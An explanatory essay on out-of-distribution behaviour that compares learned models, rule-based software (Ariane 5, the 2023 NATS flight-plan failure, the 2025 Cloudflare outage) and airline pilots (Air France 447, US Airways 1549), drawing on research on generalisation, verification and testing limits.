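# How learned systems, engineered software and people behave in unfamiliar situations

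## What counts as an unfamiliar situation, and what it means to be predictable in one

A situation is unfamiliar when it falls outside the data a learned system was trained on, the cases a program was designed for, or the experience a person has had. Machine-learning researchers, software engineers and psychologists all study behaviour in such situations, but they work largely separately and use different terms. Their findings bear on the practical question of whether a computer system that learned from examples is less predictable in unfamiliar situations than software that people wrote rule by rule, or than a person using judgement. "Predictable" has several meanings, and behaviour that is predictable in one sense is often not predictable in the others.

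### Three kinds of system

A learned system gets its behaviour from a model fitted to data or from trial and error, rather than from a programmer who writes it out. Examples include a spam filter trained on a few million sorted emails and the language model behind a chatbot. A learned system's training distribution is the set of situations that supplied its examples, together with how often each occurred. An input is out-of-distribution when it is absent from the training distribution or very improbable under it.

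That definition is easy to apply to a small filter whose owner keeps the training emails, but much harder to apply to today's large models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that developers train these models in several stages, each with its own data, and often disclose little of that data. A coding request in an odd format may be ordinary for the first stage, in which the model learned from a huge mass of text, but out-of-distribution for a later stage, in which it learned to follow instructions. If the model fails as a result, it fails at following instructions, and more knowledge would not fix that. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that image models have a related problem, which is that their good scores on older tests with distorted pictures have become hard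 to interpret. Models that learned from images across the web may generalise, that is, apply what they learned in some situations to others, or their training data may just have included the same distortions.

An engineered system follows rules that people wrote down, based on a specification or known equations. A software specification states which inputs the program must handle and what it must do with them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists defining a system's purpose separately from checking that the system meets its specification. The distinction matters because a program can pass every check against its specification and still receive an input that nobody thought to include there. For a physical model, such as an airflow simulation, the corresponding limit is the range over which its equations and approximations hold.

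A situation is unfamiliar to a person when it falls outside their experience, of which nobody has a full record. Johnson, in *Rasmussen*, summarises the engineer Jens Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into skilled movement without conscious control, stored procedures learned by teaching or practice, and explicit reasoning for unfamiliar situations. When reasoning this way, a person sets a goal, forms a plan, tries it and sees what happens, which works only if there is enough time and the person can recover from a bad first attempt. A fault that is new to an operator may still be one that the designers expected and wrote a procedure for, but if it surprised the designers too, the operator has no procedure to look up.

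Many real systems combine learned components, engineered software and people. Wang and colleagues recommend supplementing a learned model with document search, calculators, checks on the output, and a way to hand the case to a human. If a user then asks for the product of two twenty-digit numbers, the model only has to recognise that the request calls for a calculator, which is engineered and exact. When such a system fails, it helps to identify which part met the unfamiliar input, because a learned component may misread a situation that the written rules around it would have handled well, and the rules can also mishandle one that the learned component would have read correctly.

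### Why training data do not settle behaviour elsewhere

Suppose somebody pours measured amounts of water, from 0 to 10 litres, into a container behind a screen and records how much the container then holds. The output always equals the input. Two rules fit these records perfectly: "output equals input" and "output equals input, capped at 10". At 20 litres, the first rule gives 20, which is correct for a bathtub, and the second gives 10, which is correct for a ten-litre bucket. Further tests between 0 and 10 litres would not show which container is behind the screen.

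Using either rule at 20 is extrapolation, which means generalising beyond the range of what the learner saw. The choice between the rules has to depend on something other than the data, such as outside knowledge (somebody looks behind the screen), the learning method's built-in preference for one shape of rule over another, or chance. Some learned weather models seem to have an upper limit much like the bucket's.

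Chance has a surprisingly large effect on how learned systems behave in unfamiliar situations. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compared models trained by the same procedure on the same data. The models differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting values of a model's parameters. They scored equally well on new examples from the training distribution but diverged on stress tests, which are sets of inputs designed to probe one particular kind of behaviour. The researchers found this pattern in all the practical applications they examined, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from patient records.

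This divergence distinguishes the problem from a better-known one, in which a model relies on a misleading cue that does predict the right answer in the training data. Image networks often do this. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Because the ink predicts the right answer in those pictures, every model trained on them should have the same defect. But when the training data fit more than one rule, two models trained the same way can fail in different places, and the usual accuracy test cannot distinguish them beforehand.

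The 2020 experiments predate current language models, and newer work suggests that size helps models agree. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much the word predictions of identically designed models differ when only the seed changes. Late in training, the larger models moved back towards agreement faster, while the smaller ones never did. Models also agreed more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. A rare word falls short of an unfamiliar situation, but this result is consistent with models agreeing less where they have seen fewer examples.

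### What happens to the error rate when frequencies shift

The usual measure of a learned system is its expected error, a sum over situations of frequency times error:

expected error = (frequency of situation 1 × error in situation 1) + (frequency of situation 2 × error in situation 2) + …

A spam filter might misjudge 1% of newsletters and 20% of invoices. For a user whose mail is 90% newsletters and 10% invoices, the expected error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029, or about 3%. For a user with the opposite mix, it is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.181, or about 18%. The filter is the same and neither user receives any new kind of email, so the difference comes entirely from how often each kind arrives.

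A situation with a frequency of zero adds nothing to the sum, however badly the system would handle it. Suppose the container is a bathtub and the learner settled on the capped rule. If every pour is between 0 and 10 litres, the expected error is exactly 0. If one pour in a hundred is 20 litres, the expected error is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 litres, and if half the pours are 20 litres, it is 5 litres. The learner could have had a perfect test score in all three cases.

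Can anything be promised about the new setting? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the standard answer for systems that sort inputs into two classes. Their field, domain adaptation, studies how to carry a rule from one setting to a related one. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, the bound reads:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½*d* + λ

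The first term on the right is the ordinary error rate, which a developer can measure. The second term, ½*d*, comes from a distance *d* between the settings. Any two rules that the learning method could have produced disagree at some rate in the old setting and at some rate in the new one, and ½*d* is the largest change in that rate over all pairs of rules. Differences between the settings that no available rule could react to therefore add nothing to *d*. The last term, λ, is the sum of the two error rates of the single rule that does best on both settings together. It is small if users broadly agree on what spam is, because some rule then serves them all. If one user wants to read what another considers spam, λ is large, and training on the old mail cannot be expected to help much.

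The bound follows from three inequalities. In the new setting, the learned rule's error is at most the best joint rule's error plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½*d* higher than in the old setting. In the old setting, the two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors there.

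We can apply the bound to the container by asking a yes-or-no question: will it hold more than 10 litres? Under the bathtub rule the answer is yes for any pour above 10 litres, and under the bucket rule it is always no. Between 0 and 10 litres the rules give the same answer. In a new setting where half the pours are 20 litres, their answers differ half the time, so ½*d* is 0.5. The old error is 0, and λ is 0 because one of the two rules is right everywhere. The bound is then 0.5, which is exactly the error of the wrong rule. If every pour is 20 litres, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because no error rate can exceed 1.

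Even these figures required knowing how often the 20-litre pours come. In practice, a developer estimates *d* from unlabelled inputs from both settings, for instance by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better it succeeds, the further apart the settings are. Judging λ requires correct answers from the new setting, or a good reason to believe that one rule fits both. When the new situation is unknown, the developer can't estimate *d* or λ, and so can't calculate the bound. The bound also concerns error rates over many inputs, so it is of little use for an event that will happen only once.

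A better algorithm does not restore the guarantee. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, without labelled examples from the new setting, neither similar inputs nor the existence of a rule that works well in both settings is enough by itself. In one of their examples, the points are evenly spaced on a line, with training points at the odd positions, all labelled 0, and new points at the even positions, all labelled 1. The two sets of inputs can be arbitrarily close, yet the rule that was perfect in training is wrong on nearly every new point. The container example illustrates the other half of the theorem, because a rule that is right in both settings exists but the learner has no way to identify it.

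### Three senses of predictable

The bound concerns how much accuracy a system keeps when its setting changes. This is one sense of "predictable", which we can call retained performance. A driver has it if she can drive a hired van in a foreign city nearly as safely as she drives her own car.

A system is predictable in another sense if an informed observer could have said beforehand where and how it would fail. A cheap calendar watch counts to 31 in every month, so on the first of July it shows the 31st. The watch doesn't keep the right date or warn that it is wrong, but an owner who knows how it counts can predict the error in June.

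The remaining sense is recognised unfamiliarity, in which the system itself signals that a situation is beyond its ability, and then stops, asks for help or lowers its confidence. For example, a pharmacist recognises unfamiliarity when she receives a prescription for a combination of drugs she has never seen and telephones the doctor before filling it, even if she does not know the right dose.

Learned systems can also lose accuracy in a way that an observer can foresee. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with images or text that departed more and more from the training distribution. The outputs tended to drift towards one constant answer, close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. Their explanation is that an unfamiliar input matches the network's learned weights less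 well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the fixed constants in the network dominate the output.

With the right incentives, the drift also leads networks to abstain on unfamiliar inputs, which is a kind of recognition. In one set of tasks, the networks learned to predict the score for each possible response: +1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Someone guessing among ten equally likely classes without seeing the input would score 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the best constant answer, and the networks drift towards it. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including inputs altered on purpose to fool the network, and they do not claim to know exactly when the pattern holds. Further evidence is needed before extending it to chatbots, since Wang and colleagues report that text-generating models typically fail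 silently, giving fluent but wrong answers instead of abstaining.

A deeper objection to treating low confidence as a warning is that being unsure which label fits is different from recognising that none does. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane with great confidence if the aeroplane shares whatever feature separates the two animals. In one demonstration, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A common detection method, which flags inputs whose internal representation lies far from those of the training examples, scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network had not learned the features that distinguish dogs from cats because it had never needed them. This is compatible with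 the drift towards caution, which is a tendency across whole datasets, so many individual inputs can still get confident wrong answers.

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is the usual test of whether a system's confidence deserves trust. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance. Good calibration on familiar cases is weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones, because the frequencies may differ. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but he stops being so if he moves to a wetter town and keeps making the same forecast.

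### The claim to be tested

The common view is that people cope with the unfamiliar and machines do not. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) state it carefully in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, a review that grew out of a workshop of computer scientists and cognitive scientists. They write that humans "excel" at generalising from a few examples and at coping with noise, shifts and out-of-distribution data, whereas statistical AI systems "struggle to generalise beyond their training distribution". In *Humans and Machines Learn Differently*, the Bielefeld University announcement of the review's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025, Nienhaus quotes Hammer as saying that the study "shows" the difference. But the review is, by its own description, a perspective paper. It organises and interprets other people's work and does not test people and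 machines on the same unfamiliar task.

Ilievski and colleagues attribute the human advantage to strong common-sense expectations about physics and other people, which come from evolution, experience or both and often concern causes. But they write only that people "seemingly" generalise beyond what they have observed, and a person with decades of varied experience may simply find fewer situations unfamiliar, rather than handle unfamiliar ones better. The review's summary table marks both statistical and rule-based methods as lacking robustness to shifted data. The review does credit rule-based models with letting people inspect how they will treat new cases, which makes failures easier to foresee but does not help the models retain performance.

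The human half of the claim is also in doubt. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard doctoral thesis, Madan (2024) starts from the "generalization gap" between people and machines, then questions whether people really generalise beyond their experience, and reports surprising limits to how well they do. Madan traces this doubt to the empiricist philosophers, including John Locke and David Hume, who asked how anyone gets from particular experiences to general knowledge. The claim as usually stated is also only about how well people and machines keep performing, not about whose failures are easier to foresee or who is more likely to notice that something is wrong and stop.

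## Software outside its specification: Ariane 5, the 2023 UK air traffic failure and the Cloudflare outage

Because people write the rules of engineered software, an engineer can in principle work out what a program will do with an input it has never received. Three well-documented failures show the limits of this in practice. In each, software with a good record received an input its programmers had not prepared it for.

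### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The unit calculates the rocket's orientation and motion and sends them to the main computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, identical in hardware and software, with one in control and the other running as a standby. Their design, particularly the software, was almost the same as on the older Ariane 4.

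The calculation that failed was part of an alignment routine that had no purpose in flight. Before launch, the routine works out which way is down and which way is north, on the assumption that the rocket is standing still. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers let it run past the planned lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, they could resume without repeating the alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the rocket would have the same software as its predecessor. The routine therefore ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

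One of the routine's results, called horizontal bias, depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The program stored this result as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the horizontal bias became too large for the integer. The conversion then caused an exception, the signal a processor gives when it can't complete an instruction.

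The engineers did not protect every conversion because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They identified seven variables at risk of overflow and protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This reasoning was correct for horizontal bias on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

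After the exception, the software reported a failure, saved a record of the error and shut down its processor, as its specification required. This response makes sense for a random hardware fault, because a healthy spare can take over. But the standby unit was running the same program and measuring the same motion, so it had already shut down about 0.05 seconds earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and aerodynamic forces broke it apart.

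The board concluded that a ground test would have exposed the failure. A test bench cannot reproduce a launcher's accelerations, but engineers can feed an inertial unit artificial accelerometer signals for the predicted flight while a turntable reproduces the rotation. Nobody ran this test, mainly because the specification contained no Ariane 5 trajectory to test against. The project did run many simulations of complete flights, but with software stand-ins for the inertial units. It had originally planned to include the real units and dropped them in 1992, partly because they counted as already qualified and partly because the artificial signals were not precise enough. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but judged that a less precise simulation with the real units would have been better.

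After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. The project had the planned trajectory before launch, so it could easily have run the same simulation then. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's announcement of the findings, lists corrective measures that include simulating real trajectories on the unit's electronics and keeping its processor running after a fault.

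### One flight plan stops UK air traffic processing

On 28 August 2023, a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris shut down automatic flight-plan processing at NATS, the company that controls en-route air traffic over the UK. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) appointed an independent panel to investigate, and the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes how the software handled the plan.

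A flight plan lists the named waypoints along a route. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added waypoints to this one as part of its normal processing. The NATS software then looked for where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. After finding the entry point, it tried possible exit points in turn. It would accept one only if its name also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two, then came to Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software produced a route that left UK airspace long before entering it.

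The program detected that this route was not credible, raised an exception and disconnected itself to keep corrupt data from reaching air traffic controllers. A backup with the same software took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too, all within about 20 seconds. Staff could then enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the system's usual 800 in a busy period, so NATS had to restrict traffic. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others but caused no safety incidents.

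Restarting the system did not help because the plan was still at the front of the queue and made the software shut down again at each reconnection. NATS engineers first spoke to the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, more than four hours into the failure, and automatic processing resumed just under six hours after it had stopped.

In its own investigation, NATS stressed how unlikely the event was. It said that six attributes of the plan had to coincide, that this combination had not occurred in the more than 15 million plans processed since 2018, and that nobody could have tested every combination. But the system's designers had anticipated duplicate waypoint names. The design guide that NATS gave the manufacturer described how to handle them, and the manufacturer's programmers missed that logic when they wrote the code.

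An addendum to the CAA review reports that NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software in June 2024 and found that it could have handled the flight plan. That version also lacked the logic for duplicate names, but a separate check would have caught the nonsensical result and sent only that plan to staff for manual processing. The check was missing after the manufacturer largely rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS could not have noticed because it had not known the check existed.

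### A file above the limit at Cloudflare

The company Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. The network began to fail on 18 November 2025, and Cloudflare's chief executive published an account of the causes, Prince (2025), *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. One of the company's services uses a learned model to identify bots (automated visitors). A "feature file" lists the characteristics of a visit that the model uses. A change to a database's permissions caused the database to output duplicate entries, which doubled the file's size. Cloudflare's systems then distributed the file to every machine in the network.

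The software that read the file had a built-in limit on the file's size. The new file exceeded that limit and caused an error that the program did not handle, so the program crashed and visitors saw error pages. According to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, the file grew from about 60 features to more than 200. The failure occurred in the engineered code around the learned model, not in the model itself.

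Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software. According to Prince, the file that crashed the newer version did not crash this one, but caused it to give every visit a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people. Cloudflare at first suspected an attack. It restored service by putting back an earlier copy of the file.

### Is engineered software more predictable?

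Each of these systems went from normal operation to little or none because of one input. Programs are prone to such abrupt failures because the effect of a written rule can change completely at a boundary. The conversion on Ariane worked for 32,767 and would have failed for 32,768, so a test just below the boundary would not have revealed the failure just above it.

These failures could have been foreseen, because the programs had limits that an engineer could look up. Anyone who had asked what would happen on Ariane 5 if horizontal bias exceeded 32,767 could have worked out from the code and the specification that both inertial reference units would be lost. The engineers had already listed the variable among the seven at risk, but they did not connect its limit to the new trajectory. Reading the parameters of a large neural network rarely gives such a definite answer. In their review, Ilievski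 and colleagues count this ability to work out a program's behavior as an advantage of rule-based models.

This advantage shrinks as systems grow, though, because somebody has to know which code to read. NATS runs about 270 different systems, and its investigators reported that complexity and regular changes made an up-to-date map of them "effectively impossible" to maintain. They classed this as a minor finding, but the CAA panel considered it a major one. The missing check supports the panel's view. The manufacturer had written it in code a few years earlier, but the first investigation overlooked it because investigators were examining the version then in use.

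Engineered software has its greatest advantage after a failure. Investigators reproduced the Ariane failure on the ground. NATS installed a permanent fix within 21 days and could later determine by experiment what the 2018 version would have done. Researchers can also rerun a learned system on the input it failed on, but they will seldom find a single missing check that explains the error and can be restored.

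The inertial units, the NATS software and Cloudflare's newer version all recognised an unfamiliar situation only in the narrow sense that they detected an error. The Ariane units, for example, detected a failed conversion, but not that they were on a different rocket. The damage came from the response to the error, which programmers had to choose in advance for causes they had not imagined. Shutting down was tolerable for flight plans because staff could process them manually, though slowly, and keep aircraft on the ground, whereas a rocket in flight has no such fallback.

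The Ariane board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimates. That would probably have saved flight 501, because the value that overflowed was irrelevant to steering. But it is poor advice for a system whose best estimate may be badly wrong. NATS wanted above all to keep false data from its controllers, and it defended the shutdown by arguing that the software could not determine whether one flight plan was faulty or many. The CAA panel held that the software should have been designed to set the faulty plan aside and continue with the rest. I think the panel's argument is stronger, because the 2018 version could do almost exactly that.

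### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, with a computer checking each step, to show that a program meets its specification. Unlike a test, which tries particular inputs, a proof covers every input the specification allows, so it seems to be the remedy for failures caused by rare combinations, such as the six attributes of the NATS flight plan.

However, a proof always has premises. To prove that the Ariane conversion never overflows, an engineer would need to assume a maximum for horizontal bias. The proof would succeed with a maximum taken from Ariane 4's trajectory. Its logic would still be valid for Ariane 5, but its premise would be false, so it would not rule out an overflow. Attempting the proof could still have been useful, because the engineer would have had to write down the maximum, and a reviewer could then have compared it with the new trajectory.

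*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reviewed and tested three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which coordinates work across several computers. It found 16 bugs, many of them serious, including some that crashed servers.

The location of the bugs matters more than their number. Replying on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, Faria (2017) warned that the headline result might mislead and quoted more of the paper. The bugs were in the specification, the auxiliary tools and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the rest of the computer. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. The proofs apparently held, and the errors were in the parts that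 had been assumed correct.

MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* list what a proof about a verified system assumes to be correct: the operating system, the verification tools and the specification itself, which may be too weak or too strong. For instance, if a payment system's specification requires every payment to go through but does not forbid repeats, a program that charges a customer twice can still be proved correct. Verification therefore makes failures easier to foresee by narrowing the search to a list of assumptions, but it can't establish whether those assumptions will hold in a new setting.

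### Independent versions and the limits of testing

The backups for Ariane and NATS did not help because they ran the same software as the main units. This is correlated failure, in which copies fail together because of something they share. One proposed remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification and the system acts on the majority result. The method depends on the versions failing independently.

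Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 versions written independently from the same specification and ran each on a million test inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level for the problem they had set. The programmers had made mistakes in the same places, presumably because some parts of the problem are hard for everyone.

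Suppose that each of three versions fails once in 10,000 runs. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or 3 in 100 million. If each pair of versions instead shares just 1% of its failures, the chance rises to about 3 in a million, 100 times as high. Voting still helps, since a single version would fail 100 times in a million, but it helps far less than it would if failures were independent. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson described their study as a test of one hypothesis, statistical independence. It does not show that using several versions is worthless.

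Separate versions would also have inherited any error in the specification. On Ariane, every team would have received a specification that omitted the new trajectory and required a shutdown after any exception. The two NATS versions came from one manufacturer and were not independent, but they show that versions can share some faults and not others. Both lacked the logic for duplicate names, and only the 2021 version lacked the check that would have contained the damage.

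Cost has mostly confined the method to safety-critical work. NATS uses different software in its backups for radio and radar, but not for flight plans. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models make them cheap to write. Versions written by one model share an obvious source of error, so the assumption that versions fail independently, which proved false for 27 human-written programs, would need to be tested again.

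Proof and duplication do not settle whether a program is reliable enough, and Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot settle it either when lives depend on the software. A typical requirement for flight-critical aircraft systems is a failure probability of at most one in a billion for a 10-hour flight. If the probability of failure per flight is *p*, the chance of *n* flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is at most one in a billion, *n* must be large enough that this chance would be 5% or less if *p* were exactly one in a billion. That takes about 3 billion failure-free flights, or 30 billion hours, or roughly 3.4 million years. With 10,000 computers running in parallel, the test would still take about 340 years. The same calculation gives the number of failure-free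 miles needed to show that a car is safe.

Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. One uses reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers find and correct bugs, but these too require excessive testing to reach such low rates. The other is to test several versions separately, show that each is moderately reliable, and multiply their failure probabilities. That calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli concluded that no experiment can justify that assumption at such low failure rates. To show that joint failures are rare enough, a tester would have to watch for them over the same impossible number of hours.

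NATS processed 15 million flight plans without trouble over five years, but by the same arithmetic, that record could not rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of three such failures every five years. The calculation also assumes that future inputs resemble past ones in kind and frequency. Ariane 4's inertial units had never failed in this way, and no number of further Ariane 4 flights would have revealed the problem, because no Ariane 4 trajectory could produce so large a horizontal bias.

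## Airline pilots in emergencies they have not rehearsed

The programs in the previous section stopped working when they received an input that nobody had prepared them for. People expect more of airline pilots, who are in the cockpit partly to handle situations the designers did not plan for. Two accidents in 2009, less than five months apart, give opposite evidence about whether they can. A trained crew lost control of Air France flight 447 while the aircraft could still fly. On US Airways flight 1549, the two pilots lost both engines shortly after take-off, but everyone on board survived.

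### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs what followed. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes an aircraft uses to measure its speed. At 2:10:05 the speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, soon followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight computers also switched to a mode that does not prevent stalls.

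A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The remedy is to lower the nose. The copilot at the controls instead raised it from roughly 2.5 degrees to 11 within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. His colleague remarked that they had lost the speed readings, read out fault messages, noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

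At 2:10:51, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The flying pilot applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and then fell. It was losing about 10,000 feet per minute when the captain returned at 2:11:42. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

The original fault was brief. The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, and all three displays agreed again about a minute after the disconnection. They failed later because the aircraft was falling at an extreme angle. The BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without the pilot's control inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude, so the pilot's reaction disturbed the flight far more than the ice did during that time.

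All three pilots had practised a flight with unreliable airspeed in the simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, the copilots only a few months before the accident. But the exercise involved no fault messages, whereas the real event produced a stream of them, none of which mentioned unreliable speed. Pilots also practised the emergency manoeuvre at low altitude, where the danger is hitting the ground. The BEA blamed the rough first control inputs partly on a lack of practical training in flying by hand at high altitude.

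Stalls were in the training programme too, but after initial training pilots rarely experience even the approach to one. The industry's safety model relied on them still recognising the signs years later. Several cues in the cockpit were misleading. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the aircraft was going too fast. The flight director, a pair of bars showing the pilot where to steer, indicated a climb. The flying pilot may also have remembered the stall drill for take-off, which uses full thrust and a nose-up attitude of 12.5 degrees. At cruising altitude the engines have too little reserve power for that. The investigators offer this explanation only as a possibility, but if it is right, he applied a rule that is correct at take-off to a situation where it was wrong.

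Later, the warning stopped because the angle of the airflow had become so extreme that the system treated its measurements as invalid. When the pilot finally pushed the nose down, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back, so a pilot who relied on it would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. It hit a flock of geese at 15:27:11, according to the American accident investigators' report, the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). The aircraft was about 2,800 feet above the ground, and both engines lost almost all their thrust.

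Eight seconds later the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, switched on the engine ignition. He then started the auxiliary power unit, a small onboard generator, and took over the controls from the first officer. Seventeen seconds after the collision he called for the checklist for a double engine failure, which the first officer already had out. He told the controller that they were turning back to LaGuardia. When the controller offered a runway there, 54 seconds after the collision, he declined and said they might end up in the Hudson River. He asked about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, and ruled that out about half a minute later. The cockpit recording ends at 15:30:44, just before the aircraft came down on the river. One flight attendant and four passengers were seriously injured.

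The checklist was of limited use. Airbus had designed it for a failure above 20,000 feet, because airliners spend most of their time at high altitude, and had not considered writing one for low altitude. It specified a speed of 300 knots to restart the engines, but the aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the collision. The crew ran out of time during the first of its three parts and never reached the pages on landing in water. The instruction to start the auxiliary power unit came after the last step they completed, so the captain would not have started the unit if he had waited for it.

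US Airways trained its pilots for a double engine failure, but the simulator session started at 25,000 feet and pilots always restarted an engine before landing. Training for ditching, a forced landing on water, consisted of a slide presentation on a checklist that assumed at least one working engine. Neither pilot of Flight 1549 had therefore practised losing both engines at low altitude and landing on a river. The first officer had only 37 hours on the A320, though his recent training helped him find the right checklist immediately.

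The parts of the task were much more familiar. The captain had nearly 20,000 flying hours. He said his training had taught him to keep control of the aircraft, manage the situation and land as soon as possible, and he praised the airline's teamwork training because the crew had no time to discuss every decision. The failure was also obvious, and he named it within seconds of the collision. The Air France copilots noticed within about ten seconds that they had lost the speed readings, but they did not connect this with the procedure for it, and they never recognised the stall that followed. These differences make the two accidents a poor test of which crew was better, but they do suggest that people cope more easily with a new combination of practised tasks than with a situation they cannot make sense of.

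Even this successful landing had errors. The captain believed that after extending the flaps he had kept safely above the lowest recommended speed, about 145 knots, but the flight data show that the speed fell from 180 knots to 125 by touchdown. The NTSB concluded that he had difficulty holding his intended speed because he had so much to do, and that this difficulty was among the causes of the damage to the fuselage. It also attributed some of the survival to luck, because the aircraft happened to carry equipment for long flights over water, which this route did not require, and rescuers were close by.

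Both crews knew that the situation was beyond them, so they had at least some recognised unfamiliarity, as we have called it. One Air France copilot called repeatedly for the captain, and the other said that he had no control of the plane. Over the Hudson, the captain asked his first officer whether he had any ideas, and the first officer replied "actually not". Unlike a pharmacist, who can put a prescription aside and telephone the doctor, pilots have to keep flying.

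### Could flight 1549 have reached a runway?

The NTSB organised trials in Airbus simulators in Toulouse, matching the weight, wind and flight path of the real aircraft. The pilots knew in advance what would happen. In the runs that began just before the engines failed, they turned towards an airport immediately. The investigators discarded five runs because of bad data or malfunctions, leaving 15.

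| Destination | Attempts | Successful landings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

The investigators also tried returning to runway 13 after a 35-second delay, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand the failure and choose what to do. The attempt failed. One run cannot give a success rate, but a rough calculation shows why the delay matters. According to the checklist, a gliding A320 descends at about 1,600 feet per minute and covers up to 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet of height. In 35 seconds it would lose about 930 feet, or up to 2.3 miles of range. When the collision happened, the aircraft was about 4.5 miles from the nearest runway end at LaGuardia and heading away from the airport.

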